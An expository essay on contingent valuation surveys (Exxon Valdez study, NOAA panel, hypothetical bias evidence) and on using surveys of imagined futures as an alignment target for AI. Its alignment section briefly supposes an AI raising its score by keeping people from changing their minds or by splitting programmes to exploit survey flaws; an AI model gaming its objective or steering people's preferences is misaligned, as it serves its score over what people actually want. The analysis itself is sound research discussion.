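# Surveys about imagined futures as a guide to what people want from AI

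## How economists came to ask people about things nobody can buy

In a survey about imagined futures, a researcher might describe several futures with very advanced artificial intelligence (AI), ask a sample of the public which they would prefer, and give the result to an AI system as its goal. Nobody has lived in any of these futures, so researchers can't check the answers against what people do in them. Economists have faced a similar difficulty since the 1940s, when a few of them proposed using surveys to value things that aren't sold, such as clean rivers. This led to a method called contingent valuation, in which a survey describes a public good or a programme and asks respondents what they would pay for it, or how they would vote if it cost them a certain sum. Economists have argued over the method for more than thirty years, and their debate has produced a good deal of evidence on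 how far to trust such answers.

Economists treat a preference as a ranking, in which a person prefers one thing to another if she would take it when she could have either. If a woman tells her neighbour that she likes the bakery's bread better than the supermarket's, that is a stated preference. If she then walks past the supermarket, where a loaf costs $3, and pays $6 at the bakery, that is a revealed preference, because the choice cost her money. Her willingness to pay is the largest sum she would give up for the loaf. The purchase shows only that this is at least $6. If she would still buy the loaf at $8 but not at $9, her willingness to pay lies between the two. Her willingness to accept is the smallest sum for which she would sell the loaf once she owned it.

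### Values that leave no trail

Economists can often find revealed preferences even where there are no prices. A lake has no price tag, but the distance people drive to it gives a clue to what the visit is worth to them. *Constructing markets* (Banzhaf, 2016), a history of the valuation controversy, describes how, around 1960, Marion Clawson and Jack Knetsch turned this idea into a way of valuing outdoor recreation.

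Suppose a woman in Ohio will never see Alaska but cares whether its coast is clean. If oil covers that coast, she buys the same groceries and takes the same holidays as before. Economists call what she has lost existence value, non-use value or passive-use value. John Krutilla brought the idea into economics in 1967. As Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) note in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, economists often say that passive use leaves no behavioural trace. Researchers who want to put a figure on it therefore have to ask people.

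The proposal to ask people is older than the concept. Portney (1994), in *The Contingent Valuation Debate*, traces it to 1947, when S. V. Ciriacy-Wantrup was writing about soil erosion. Less erosion means less silt in the streams, a benefit to everyone nearby that nobody can buy separately. Ciriacy-Wantrup suggested asking people what they would pay for it, but never tried this himself. Robert Davis, a Harvard doctoral student, was the first to do so, when he interviewed visitors to the Maine woods in the early 1960s. By Banzhaf's account, Davis asked each visitor whether they would still have come if the journey had cost a certain amount more, then raised the amount until they said no or lowered it until they said yes. He and Knetsch later compared the results with those from the travel-distance method for the same woods and found them close. That was encouraging, but the people interviewed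 used the woods, so there was a second method to check their answers against.

Many economists distrusted the approach. Milton Friedman argued that people's understanding of their own actions need not match a scientific description of them. Paul Samuelson thought that selfish people would give false signals about public goods, pretending to be less interested than they were so that others would pay. Such doubts might have confined the method to a small part of environmental economics if changes in American law had not created a demand for it. A 1980 statute, usually known as Superfund, let government trustees sue polluters for damage to natural resources, and in 1989 a federal appeals court ruled that the damages should include existence values. Contingent valuation was the only method available for estimating those values.

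### The Exxon Valdez survey

On 24 March 1989, a few months before that ruling, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. By the end of the summer, oil had reached more than 1,000 miles of shoreline. Few people visit the area, so any loss to the public was mostly in passive use. The State of Alaska, preparing to sue, hired a team of economists and survey researchers led by Richard Carson and Robert Mitchell to measure that loss.

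*A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 1992) describes eighteen months of preparation, with focus groups and four pilot surveys, before interviewers visited a random sample of American homes in early 1991. They completed 1,043 interviews, a response rate of 75 percent. By chance, the sample included no Alaskan households, so hardly anyone in it used Prince William Sound.

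The interview took about 40 minutes, and nearly half of that was spent giving information. The interviewer first used maps and photographs to show where the oil had gone, how many birds and mammals had died, and how soon scientists expected the populations to recover. The interviewer said that without action, another spill of the same kind was almost certain within ten years. The proposed programme would have two Coast Guard ships escort every tanker through the Sound, to prevent an accident or contain the oil if one happened. A special tax on oil companies and a one-off tax on each household would pay for it. Before the vote, the interviewer read out some reasons for voting against, such as that the household might not be able to afford it, so that nobody would feel ashamed to vote no. The respondent then voted for or against the programme at a stated cost.

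That cost was $10, $30, $60 or $120, assigned to households at random. Carson and colleagues reported in 2003 that 67 percent voted for the programme at $10, 52 percent at $30, 51 percent at $60 and 34 percent at $120. Each respondent then voted again at a second price, higher after a yes and lower after a no. The team preferred a vote to an open question about the most people would pay, partly because, under certain conditions, a single yes-or-no vote gives people no reason to answer untruthfully.

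When two designs were defensible, the researchers chose the one likely to produce a lower figure. They showed no pictures of oily birds and counted "not sure" as a no. They also asked how much people would pay to prevent a future spill. In theory, the correct measure of harm already done was the least compensation people would accept for it, but respondents tend to find questions about compensation implausible.

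Accounts of the study give several totals. The median household, the one in the middle when ranked by willingness to pay, would have paid $31. Multiplying that by about 90.8 million English-speaking households gives $2.8 billion, with a margin of sampling error from $2.4 billion to $3.2 billion. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, rounds this to about $3 billion. A true total would use the mean, which is higher because a minority would pay a great deal. But the mean depends heavily on assumptions about that minority, because the survey could establish that somewhat under 9 percent of respondents would pay more than $250, but not how much more. With the most cautious assumption, the 2003 article puts the mean at $53.60 and the total at $4.87 billion. A statistical curve that fits the answers well gives $79.20 and $7.19 billion. Totals based on the same interviews therefore differ by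 a factor of two and a half, and the team called its $2.8 billion a lower bound.

Support fell overall as the price rose, which is the least one would expect from people who had heard the price, though it hardly changed between $30 and $60. When another survey organisation repeated the questionnaire nationally two years later, the estimates were almost identical. That is good evidence that the questionnaire gives stable results, but it doesn't show that the households would have paid.

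The settlement can't confirm the survey's estimate either. Exxon settled with Alaska and the federal government in 1991 for $1 billion, and had spent over $2 billion more on clean-up and restoration. Carson adds these together to get a settlement of approximately $3 billion, which is close to the survey's figure. But how much of the clean-up spending should count as compensation was open to dispute, and companies settle lawsuits for many reasons. Including passive use clearly made a large difference to the estimated damage, since a separate estimate put the value of the recreation days lost in the Sound at about $4 million.

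### Exxon's conference

Exxon, in Banzhaf's telling, put large sums into research on whether the method could work at all. A company in its position would normally have attacked the government's figure and brought experts with a lower one. The research remained useful after the settlement because the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal agency for the oceans, was writing rules for future spills under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Exxon's researchers, among them Peter Diamond, Jerry Hausman and Daniel McFadden, presented their work at a conference in 1992. The overall conclusion was that contingent valuation was unreliable. According to Whitehead (2024), in *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods*, Exxon also invited supporters of the method, many of them consultants to Alaska, to comment.

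Both sides were working for a party to the dispute. Maas and Svorenčík (2017) point out in *Fraught with Controversy*, their study of the consulting behind the case, that such work mostly stays hidden in litigation. This is a reason to examine closely how each side chose its tests, but a weaker reason to dismiss the criticisms, some of which predate the funding. By 1984, Knetsch, who had turned sceptical, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman were circulating evidence that people would pay about as much for a small part of an environmental good as for the whole.

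### The panel of 1993

NOAA asked a panel to judge the method. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, both Nobel laureates in economics, chaired the panel, and the other members were three economists and a survey researcher, Howard Schuman. Solow and Schuman had advised the Alaska study, although its authors took sole responsibility for it. Arrow had shown some sympathy for the method at a government meeting in 1984, where he judged that estimates could be off by 50 percent in either direction and still be informative.

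*Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) began from a limitation that no survey design can remove, which is that passive use leaves no "behavioral trails" against which to check people's answers. The panel noted that any other method of valuing passive use would have the same defect. Researchers can partly get around it by giving people a real chance to pay for a similar good. The few such experiments that existed in 1993 pointed to hypothetical bias, a gap between what people say they would do and what they do when the choice is real.

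Six further worries followed. The first was that answers can be inconsistent with rational choice. In one survey, people offered about as much to save 2,000 birds from oil-filled ponds as to save 200,000. This is an example of scope insensitivity, in which answers barely change when the amount at stake changes greatly. The second worry was that the sums looked too large given how many similar causes there are. The panel doubted that a household would really pay $50, or even $5, to prevent each of the many kinds of environmental damage one can think of, because the bill could exceed its income. It did not mind that national totals ran to billions, since it is hard to have an intuition about a reasonable total. The third worry, closely related to the second, was that few surveys had forcefully reminded people of their limited budgets.

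The fourth concerned information. Respondents need to understand and believe the situation they are asked to value. Answering about a different situation because the stated one isn't credible is called scenario rejection. For example, someone who thinks the authorities always play down accidents will value a worse accident than the one in the questionnaire. Fifth, it is sometimes unclear whose answers should count; researchers valuing another spill had sampled only Washington State and British Columbia. Sixth, people's answers may express public spirit, or the "warm glow" of giving to a good cause, rather than what the particular programme is worth to them.

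The panel also touched on two other failures. One is the protest response, where someone rejects the question or its terms, for example by answering no because they think the oil company should pay. The other is the framing effect, where answers change even though only the description has changed.

Arrow and colleagues gave two reasons for requiring consistent answers instead of taking people's values as they come. The first was that economists do not know how to reason about values without assuming some rationality, and that any award of damages would be arbitrary without that assumption. The second was that nothing outside the survey can confirm an answer, so "some form of internal consistency is the least we would need" to believe that it corresponds to anything. But a respondent who doubled every sum she stated would be perfectly consistent and still wrong. A survey can therefore pass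 every internal test and mislead, which makes failing a test more informative than passing one.

The panel then set out demanding guidelines. Surveys should use face-to-face interviews if possible, put the question as a vote on a programme with a cost, remind people of substitutes and their budgets, and give them the option of not answering. Surveyors would bear the burden of proof, and a finding would be unreliable on this ground alone if people's answers did not respond enough to the size of the damage. By Carson's account, these recommendations largely followed what the Alaska team had done, with this last requirement, on scope, as the one major exception.

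The panel concluded that, on those terms, such surveys can give estimates "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process". They could be only a starting point because hypothetical markets tend to overstate what people will pay, and the panel saw no mechanical correction for this. A court would have to weigh a survey together with other evidence and hear both sides on its faults. The panel compared these surveys to market research on products that do not exist yet, where practitioners had found surveys better at showing which of two things people want more than at showing how much they would pay for either. That is mildly good news for anyone who wants people to rank imagined futures, although they have no sales figures to check the answers against, as market researchers eventually do.

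### Practical or hopeless

Almost twenty years later, the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* printed the two opposing positions in one issue. Carson argued that contingent valuation was a practical alternative where prices are missing. He held that research since 1993 had either answered the large objections or shown that the same oddities appear in real markets, and that leaving passive use out of the accounts amounts to valuing it at zero. Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, wrote that he had once been dubious about the method and now found it hopeless. He named three problems: hypothetical bias, the large gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept, and scope insensitivity. He suspected that all three arise because respondents have no settled preference to report and are "inventing their answers on the fly". A preference that a person forms while answering the question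 is usually called a constructed preference. Until these problems were solved, Hausman wanted such surveys to have "zero weight in public decision-making".

Carson and Hausman disagree partly about what happens if nobody does the survey. Carson expects the value to be left out of the calculation. Hausman expects experts to work out what restoration requires and legislators to decide the rest, as they would have to do anyway. These expectations make it easier for Carson to defend the surveys and for Hausman to reject them, and evidence about survey answers cannot settle which expectation is right.

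Economists have disagreed about the method ever since. Haab and colleagues (2013), in *From Hopeless to Curious?*, replied to Hausman that the debate was ongoing and that dismissing the method was unwarranted. After the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, BP paid for a new round of critical studies, which McFadden and Kenneth Train published as a book in 2017. Whitehead, who had worked on a survey for Florida's case against BP, wrote that the book generalised too broadly from relatively low-quality data, but granted that some of its concerns were legitimate. Meanwhile, the method has spread. *Contingent valuation method*, a guide for governments from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), cites a 2011 bibliography with more than 7,500 entries from over 130 countries, and still calls the method controversial.

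## From survey answers to a goal for an AI: the argument and its premises

The NOAA panel would have allowed a survey's estimate in court only as a starting point for argument between lawyers and experts. Survey answers would have to meet a much higher standard to serve as the goal of an AI. An AI system's alignment target is whatever its makers build or train it to bring about or respect. That could be a set of rules, the wishes of whoever is using it, or people's judgments of described futures, the possible worlds that a survey puts into words. An AI with the last of these targets would predict which futures each of its actions makes more likely, and favour actions that lead towards the futures people rated highly.

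AI companies already train chatbots on people's judgments, mostly of replies. A rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The rater can see the answers themselves, but someone judging a future has only a description of it.

### The will of humanity as a target

Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) proposed such a target most explicitly, in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*. Andrew Konya works at Remesh, whose software runs discussions among large groups. The paper starts from the belief that humanity should choose its own future. It argues that every powerful system, whether a government or an AI, steers towards some range of futures, so whoever picks the target for an all-powerful system in effect picks what happens to everyone. For humanity to make that choice, the target would have to be "the will of humanity".

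The term "will" comes from Thomas Hobbes, who used it for the last appetite or aversion before a person acts. Konya and colleagues define it much more broadly, as the complete set of a person's considered judgments across all possible futures, which determine what she voluntarily does. The will of humanity is everyone's wills taken together, including the parts that conflict.

They propose to record this in a table called the Will matrix, with a row for every living person and a column for every "item". An item is anything that carries information about a possible future, such as the sentence "Humans no longer eat animals", a video of how the world might look, or a virtual-reality tour of a planned city. Each cell holds a number for how closely that item fits that person's will.

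Nobody could fill in the whole table. Konya and colleagues imagine that every person on Earth adds one item and then spends a year doing nothing but judging items, at ten seconds each. Each person would judge about three million of the roughly eight billion items, filling only 0.04 percent of the table. Software would have to estimate the other cells, for example by guessing a person's answers from those of people who have answered similarly.

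Their standard for measurement is also stricter than most surveys could meet. They hold that people show their will only through voluntary acts, so measuring it requires acts whose effect on the future everyone involved understands. Voting in an election qualifies, as did an online consultation in Taiwan that influenced the rules for ride-sharing. Simply asking people what they want doesn't qualify, so by this standard an ordinary poll about the far future, whose answers have no effect, doesn't measure will.

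The proposal ends with a formula for choosing actions. At each moment, the system lists its possible actions, predicts the futures each might lead to, scores those futures against the table, and picks the action with the highest expected score, summed over all later times. The scores reflect people's will at the time the system acts, so it cannot raise its score by making future people easier to please. It may, however, be able to raise its score by keeping people from changing their minds, since a change would later steer it away from the futures they favour now. The formula must also combine billions of conflicting judgments into one score, and Konya and colleagues take no firm position on the right way to do this. They describe their solutions as sketches, or even hypotheses.

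### From futures to objectives

Researchers were still citing the 2023 preprint in September 2026, for example in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (2026). Konya's later work takes up parts of the idea. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) sets out more precisely how judgments of futures could guide an AI. In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), Konya, Thorburn and colleagues worked with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders.

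They write φ(h, f) for how well a future f fits the will of a person h, and Δp(f | a) for how much an action a changes the probability of that future. How well the action seems to fit the person is then

φ(h, a) = Σ φ(h, f) × Δpₕ(f | a)

where the sum runs over all possible futures and the small h marks the person's own prediction. Suppose there are only two possible futures, and a woman scores a world of guaranteed jobs at 0.8 and a world of guaranteed incomes at 0.2. She thinks a certain law would raise the chance of the jobs world from 50 to 60 percent and lower the chance of the other from 50 to 40. The law then scores 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.06 with her. If she has its effect backwards, the true score is −0.06, and she will support a law that leads away from the world she wants.

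Konya and colleagues call this mixture of wishes and predictions "normative-empirical conflation". Their remedy is to ask people only what they want, and to leave the predictions to the best model of the world available, which for now means human experts. With H for a group of people and p* for the best prediction, the ideal would be

φ(H, a) = Σ φ(H, f) × Δp*(f | a)

They concede that this won't work, because nobody can list all possible futures and ask a person about each. So they put objectives between people and futures. An objective j is something that a future either achieves or doesn't. People say how far they support each objective, and a future's score is roughly the total support for the objectives it achieves. This gives

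φ(H, a) ≈ Σ φ(H, j) × Δp*(j | a)

so an action scores well if it makes well-supported objectives more likely.

The approximation makes the task manageable, but it can't capture some preferences. Because the formula adds up the scores, it can't represent a person who wants free time only if her friends have it too. Because a future either meets an objective or doesn't, "lift people out of poverty" counts the same for a million people as for a billion, unless the objective specifies a number.

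Konya and colleagues tried the method on chatbot replies about mental health. About 300 Americans discussed which outcomes a chatbot should bring about or avoid. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 drafted objectives from the statements that won broad agreement, seven mental health experts revised the objectives, and about 300 people then voted on them. One objective was that a user in a high-risk situation avoids impulsive actions. Between 96 and 98 percent supported each set of objectives, compared with 76 percent for a mental health policy from an earlier, similar process. The team suspects that people agree more easily when their differing predictions are set aside.

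That is plausible, but these objectives are also easy to support because nobody had to give anything up for them. Support for the Alaskan escort ships roughly halved between the lowest price and the highest. The sample was also unusually keen on AI. In it, 29 percent of people were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 10 percent in a 2023 Pew survey.

The experts then wrote rules for the chatbot's behaviour, and a language model graded 65 replies against them. Its grades correlated closely (0.84) with the experts' judgments of whether the replies served the objectives. The method worked reasonably well in a field where experts have seen many patients and know something about what helps. But there are no comparable experts on life in a world with superintelligence (AI far beyond human level).

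### What pollsters have asked

Surveys about whole futures have used much simpler methods. In 2017, the physicist Max Tegmark published *Life 3.0*, which sets out twelve ways the coming millennia might go, depending on whether anyone builds superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, put a survey on its website to go with the book. It asked people whether they wanted superintelligence, who should control it if it arrived, and which of the twelve scenarios they preferred. In *Superintelligence survey*, Tegmark (2017) reported the answers of the first 14,866 people as a running tally and invited readers to add their own. The tally can't show what the public prefers, however many people answer, because it includes only people who found the page and chose to respond, many of them presumably because they were interested in the book.

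The descriptions were also a problem. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (2017), a quick guide to the twelve scenarios, sometimes describes a whole civilisation in a single sentence. In "1984", a human-led "Orwellian surveillance state" bans certain kinds of AI research and so permanently ends progress towards superintelligence. In "Reversion", society returns to a pre-technological life in the style of the Amish. Someone who rejects "1984" may object to halting AI, to surveillance, or just to anything called Orwellian, and we can't tell which from their answer.

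Blue Rose Research, an American polling firm that also tests how well political videos win support for Democrats, has asked about a narrower set of futures. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* describes a survey in which the firm asked 12,000 Americans what they would want if robots and AI did almost all paid work. The most common answer to who should own the robots and AI systems was that every citizen should own an equal share. Even more people wanted AI companies to share their profits with the public. Respondents preferred a government guarantee of a job to a basic income without work. Few liked the prospect of being free to do whatever interested them. Even among young people and non-voters, who were the most favourable, fewer than 30 percent thought it was a good thing.

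In *Building an unpopular world*, Teslo (2026) reported a newer Blue Rose poll in November of just over 2,000 people chosen to represent American adults. Of these, 65 percent rejected a world without work, 20 percent welcomed it and 15 percent were unsure. On living in a world run by superintelligent AI, 59 percent rejected it. Teslo points out that Blue Rose asked about futures that AI companies present as success, and takes the answers as a rejection of AI "gone right".

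People outside America seem to lean the same way on work. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* asked 1,041 people in 64 countries to choose between two societies in which AI handles most tasks. Fifty-two percent chose a "Guaranteed Jobs Society", with shorter hours and better conditions, and 39 percent chose a "Guaranteed Income Society", where work is no longer central. The respondents came from an online panel and two-thirds were under 35, so the figures are a weaker guide to what people worldwide would choose.

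Other answers in the same survey are harder to reconcile. If AI automated many jobs, 57 percent of respondents would want free public services for their community, and 10 percent would want cash. But when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67 percent chose cash sent straight to people, and only 9 percent chose government grants or better public services. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust governments to provide them. Both answers may well be sincere, but an AI given the answers to only one question would build clinics or send money depending on which question it was.

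Some critics think that questions of this kind shouldn't count at all. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) reported that 69 percent of Americans thought AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, dismissed this as an answer to a "science-fiction hypothetical". ITIF thought that another result in the same report showed actual public sentiment, with 44 percent optimistic and 41 percent pessimistic about AI's future development. But the more ordinary questions don't get consistent answers either. When Blue Rose asked about AI's long-term impact on society, only 18 percent were optimistic and 39 percent were pessimistic.

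### Six premises

These pollsters wanted to inform debate about policy, and none of them proposed to hand the results to an AI. Getting from their kind of data to a goal for an AI takes an argument with at least six premises:

1. People would choose as they say. Given a real choice between the futures, they would pick the one they picked in the survey.
2. Their answers track magnitude. If one future is much better or worse than another, or affects many more people, the answers differ accordingly.
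3. Equivalent descriptions get equivalent answers.
4. People accept the question. They believe the description and answer on its terms, instead of protesting or imagining some other situation.
5. People can judge a life they have not lived.
6. Someone can combine the answers of many people into one ranking or score.

If all six premises hold, people really would prefer a future that does better in the combined answers, and an AI that steers towards that future gives them what they want.

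The argument also assumes that an AI ought to give people what they want. *Justice After Identity* (2026) disputes this, arguing that preferences can be prejudiced, uninformed or self-defeating. It treats them as evidence about what an AI should do, but not as the final standard. Surveys can't settle that disagreement, but surveys and related experiments can test much of the rest of the argument.

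*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, an online catalogue of hopeful scenarios, covers much the same ground in fewer conditions. For an AI that works from human preferences, it lists the assumptions that someone can extract the preferences "without distortion" and that people who disagree will either come to agree or be able to compromise. Distortions of different kinds can occur separately. A man might say he would choose the world of guaranteed incomes, and choose it when the choice is real, but two years later be bored and lonely and wish he had chosen otherwise. Premise 1 would then be true of him and premise 5 false. A woman might give the same answer under every wording, as premise 3 requires, and still rate a benefit to a million people as highly as the same benefit to a billion.

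Several premises could also fail together. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, stress that the setting in which people decide shapes their preferences, and that researchers seldom capture those preferences objectively. Hausman goes further and suspects that respondents invent their answers on the spot. If he is right, respondents may have no settled preference for a later choice to match, and there may be no reason to expect two wordings of a question to get the same answer.

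Contingent valuation can meet premise 6 by measuring everything in dollars and adding them up, though this gives more weight to people with more money. Rankings of futures are harder to combine. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are ranking a world of guaranteed jobs, a world of guaranteed incomes and a world that has halted AI. Ana ranks them jobs, incomes, halt. Ben ranks them incomes, halt, jobs, and Carla ranks them halt, jobs, incomes. Two of the three prefer jobs to incomes, two prefer incomes to a halt, and two prefer a halt to jobs. Each option therefore loses to another in a majority vote. Kenneth Arrow, who later co-chaired the NOAA panel, proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of conditions that most people would find reasonable.

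Scores like φ avoid the circle because an AI can add them up, but adding them makes sense only if Ana's 0.8 means as much as Ben's. A person who wants more influence also has a reason to exaggerate. Konya and colleagues (2023) hope that discussion will change people's preferences and turn up options that suit more people. That may often happen, but it leaves open what to do when it doesn't. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), an analysis of people's preferences about AI in the PRISM dataset, found open controversy over matters such as how human-like an AI should seem. It suggests that companies might adapt their models' outputs to different users. That could work for chatbots, but Ana, Ben and Carla will all have to live in the same future.

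### A guide, a constraint and a quantity to maximise

How close to true the premises must be depends on how people use the answers. The least demanding use is as a rough guide for policy, which only requires the answers to point in roughly the right direction. CSAIP, a group that works on economic policy for AI, surveyed 56,000 Americans about 79 policies. In *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), it says that it doesn't simply endorse the most popular policies, since they may not be the best. Legislators can treat the answers the same way, weighing them against costs and expert advice, and can repeal policies that turn out badly. When Blue Rose asked how the government should protect Americans from losing jobs to AI, 54 percent chose creating good jobs and 17 percent chose direct income support. Even if both figures were off by ten points, legislators could still conclude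 that more people favor creating good jobs than direct income support.

*Call for submissions choice of futures survey questions*, a plan for a public survey on the trade-offs between futures, warns that if the public doesn't make its preferences known, corporations, wealthy interest groups and technocrats will decide for it. Carson made a similar point about leaving out passive use. This risk is a good reason to give survey answers some weight, but it doesn't follow that an AI should give weight to nothing else.

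Survey answers could also constrain an AI that pursues some other goal, by ruling out actions the public rates too poorly. Konya and colleagues (2024) suggest blocking a model's outputs or actions when they score below a threshold, or checking a model against public will before its release. For this use, the answers must reliably separate acceptable options from unacceptable ones, but they needn't rank the acceptable ones. If most people reject a world run by superintelligent AI, a rule against bringing that world about requires only that the rejection be real. Errors would still cause the AI to refuse some good actions and allow some bad ones.

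The formula in the 2023 paper makes the answers a quantity to maximise, which is the most demanding way to use them. An AI that maximises expected scores has to weigh the chance of one future against the chance of another. Suppose an action leads to a wonderful future with 90 percent probability and a terrible one with 10 percent. To compare this with a safe, middling future, the AI needs to know how much better the wonderful future is than the middling one, and how much worse the terrible one is. A finding that 52 percent prefer one society and 39 percent another doesn't provide that information.

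Even then, some errors would do no harm. If everyone's scores were twice as high as they should be, the same action would still come out on top. Random errors are more serious, because the future with the highest score tends to be one whose score is too high. Suppose all the futures are equally good, and each score contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best-scoring of three futures will look about 0.8 points better than it is, the best of a thousand 3.2 points better, and the best of a million 4.9. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. The problem is small for a pollster comparing two societies, but large for an AI searching through millions of possibilities.

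Systematic errors can be worse, because an AI could exploit them repeatedly. Taken at face value, the near-equal sums in the NOAA panel's bird example mean that a hundred separate programmes, each saving 2,000 birds, are worth about a hundred times as much as one programme that saves all 200,000. An AI that maximised the total could raise its score about a hundredfold by splitting up the programme, without saving any more birds. A legislator who read the same survey would probably notice that something had gone wrong, but the AI would have no reason to object, because its score would have risen.

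## Hypothetical bias: the gap between saying and doing

The first of the six premises is that people, given a real choice, would pick what they picked in the survey. When they wouldn't, their answers have hypothetical bias, which economists usually express as the ratio of stated value to real value. Suppose a town asks 100 residents whether they would each give $20 to plant trees in the park, and 60 say yes. It also asks another 100 residents, picked in the same way, to hand over the $20, and 30 do. The average stated gift is $12 and the average real gift is $6, so the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means no bias, and a ratio below 1 means that people give more than they say they would.

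This ratio doesn't show why people said they would pay when they wouldn't. One of the 60 may have lied, while another may have sincerely believed he would pay, and both raise the ratio by the same amount. But a man who would have paid on the day of the survey, then refused a month later because he had lost his job, gave an answer that was true at the time. The town keeps such changes out of the comparison by asking two similar groups in the same week.

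Wrongly predicting one's own feelings doesn't affect the ratio. If a woman gives the $20 she said she would and then finds that the trees bring her no pleasure, her mistake falls under premise 5.

### Two creeks in Montana

To measure the bias, researchers need a criterion test, which compares survey answers with real choices about the same thing. This is fairly easy for things people buy, and economists have done it with strawberries and hunting permits. It is much harder for passive-use value, the value people place on something without using it. Duffield and Patterson (1991), in *Field Testing Existence Values*, described what they believed was the first field test for a good valued mainly in this way.

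The good was water in two small Montana streams, Swamp Creek and Big Creek, where rare fish spawn but had too little water. A 1989 state law let Montana's wildlife agency lease water from willing sellers and leave it in the stream. The Nature Conservancy, a conservation charity, ran a trust fund to pay for the leases. In November 1990 the researchers wrote to thousands of people who held Montana fishing licences, about half of them from other states. Some letters asked for a real donation. Others, with the same letterhead and brochure, asked whether the person would donate if contacted in the next month, and how much. Both versions suggested sums from $10 to $250.

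Among the Montana residents who replied, 33 percent of those asked a hypothetical question said they would give, but only 13 percent of those asked for money gave any. Among anglers from other states, the figures were 56 and 44 percent. The people who gave money gave about as much as the hypothetical givers said they would, so the bias was mostly in whether people would give and hardly at all in how much.

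About 19 percent of residents answered the hypothetical letter, but only 9 percent answered the real request, so the size of the bias depends on who is included in the average. The dollar amounts below come from Duffield and Patterson, and each ratio is the stated gift divided by the real one.

| Average gift per | Residents: stated | Residents: real | Ratio | Other states: stated | Other states: real | Ratio |
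|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person giving | $14.92 | $17.69 | 0.8 | $31.85 | $28.43 | 1.1 |
| Survey returned | $4.64 | $2.24 | 2.1 | $17.36 | $12.60 | 1.4 |
| Letter delivered | $0.88 | $0.20 | 4.4 | $4.74 | $1.63 | 2.9 |

For residents, the same mailing gives anything from a slight understatement to an overstatement by a factor of more than four. The bottom row assumes that everyone who ignored the letter didn't care about the fish at all. Applying the top row to the whole population would mean assuming that those people cared as much as the donors, which is hard to defend. The middle row is probably the fairest, though it still assumes that people who reply resemble people who don't.

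Real donations are also an imperfect measure of what people value. Water in the creek benefits everyone who cares about the fish, so a person can value it and leave others to pay, which economists call free riding. Duffield and Patterson conceded that free riding makes it doubtful whether the cash gifts were a true criterion. Part of the gap may come from people donating less than the water was worth to them, rather than from survey respondents exaggerating.

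A third version of the letter came from the University of Montana, had no brochure, and mentioned only a trust fund that "could be established". Of the residents who answered it, 20 percent said they would give, which is closer to the real 13 percent than the charity's 33 percent. Stewart Allen, a social psychologist who helped design the surveys, had expected stated and real giving to agree better the more alike the two situations were, which would have made the university's vague letter the least accurate. Only the university sent reminders, but the order was the same in the first week, before any went out. Perhaps a letter from a charity makes people more eager to seem generous.

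Duffield, Neher and colleagues (2007) repeated the main parts of the experiment in 2005, contacting each person up to five times, and reported the results in *Field testing existence values for riparian ecosystems*. Stated donations averaged about double the real ones among both residents and outsiders, so the close match in amounts in 1990 is unreliable.

### A low median and a long tail

Results vary so much between experiments that economists have pooled them in meta-analyses. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) covers 83 comparisons from 28 studies, all of which measured willingness to pay in money and used the same kind of question for the stated and the real values. The ratio of stated to real value ranged from 0.76 to 25.08. The median was 1.35, so in half of the comparisons people overstated by about a third or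 less. The mean was 2.60 because a few ratios were very high. The ten highest averaged 10.3, and the other 73 averaged 1.54.

How serious hypothetical bias looks depends a good deal on which average you use. Murphy and colleagues thought the problem might be smaller than most economists supposed. But they could find no pattern in the extreme cases, so they warned against dismissing them as flukes.

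They did find that the ratio of stated to actual payments rose with the sum people stated. Their simplest model predicts almost no bias at $10, a ratio of 1.5 at $21.50 and a ratio of 2 at $32.50. Some of this increase is inevitable, because exaggeration makes the stated sum larger. If two people would both pay $10 but one of them says $30, the larger answer automatically has the larger ratio.

In *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* (2019), Atozou, Tamini and colleagues assembled 462 observations from 87 studies and concluded that people overstate their willingness to pay by a factor of two. That figure reflects the mean, 2.11; the median was 1.41. Where researchers had done nothing to reduce the bias, the mean was 2.52 and the median 1.58. The similarity to the 2005 results is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Atozou and colleagues drew on the studies in the earlier meta-analyses.

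Researchers agree much less about what makes the bias large or small. Atozou and colleagues compared earlier meta-analyses. Three found less bias for private goods, such as food, and one found more. Two found that students exaggerate more than other people, while others found no clear difference. Penn and Hu (2018) covered 131 studies in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* and failed to reproduce some earlier findings. For instance, auctions reduced the bias little more than a referendum question did.

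Hypothetical bias also varies by field of research. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani and Bliemer, 2021) reviewed surveys in which people choose between options that differ in several features, such as price and quality. Studies of health choices often found negligible bias, studies of shopping and transport usually found a lot, and environmental studies gave mixed results.

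Even the direction of the bias varies, and in the second part of the review, Haghani and colleagues define it without assuming that people overstate. In transport research, most studies find that people value saving travel time less in surveys than their real journeys imply. The reviewers also note that few studies compare hypothetical choices with choices in ordinary life. Most tests used an experiment with some real consequences, and only seven observed people choosing naturally, without knowing that anyone was watching.

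### Why people might say yes and not pay

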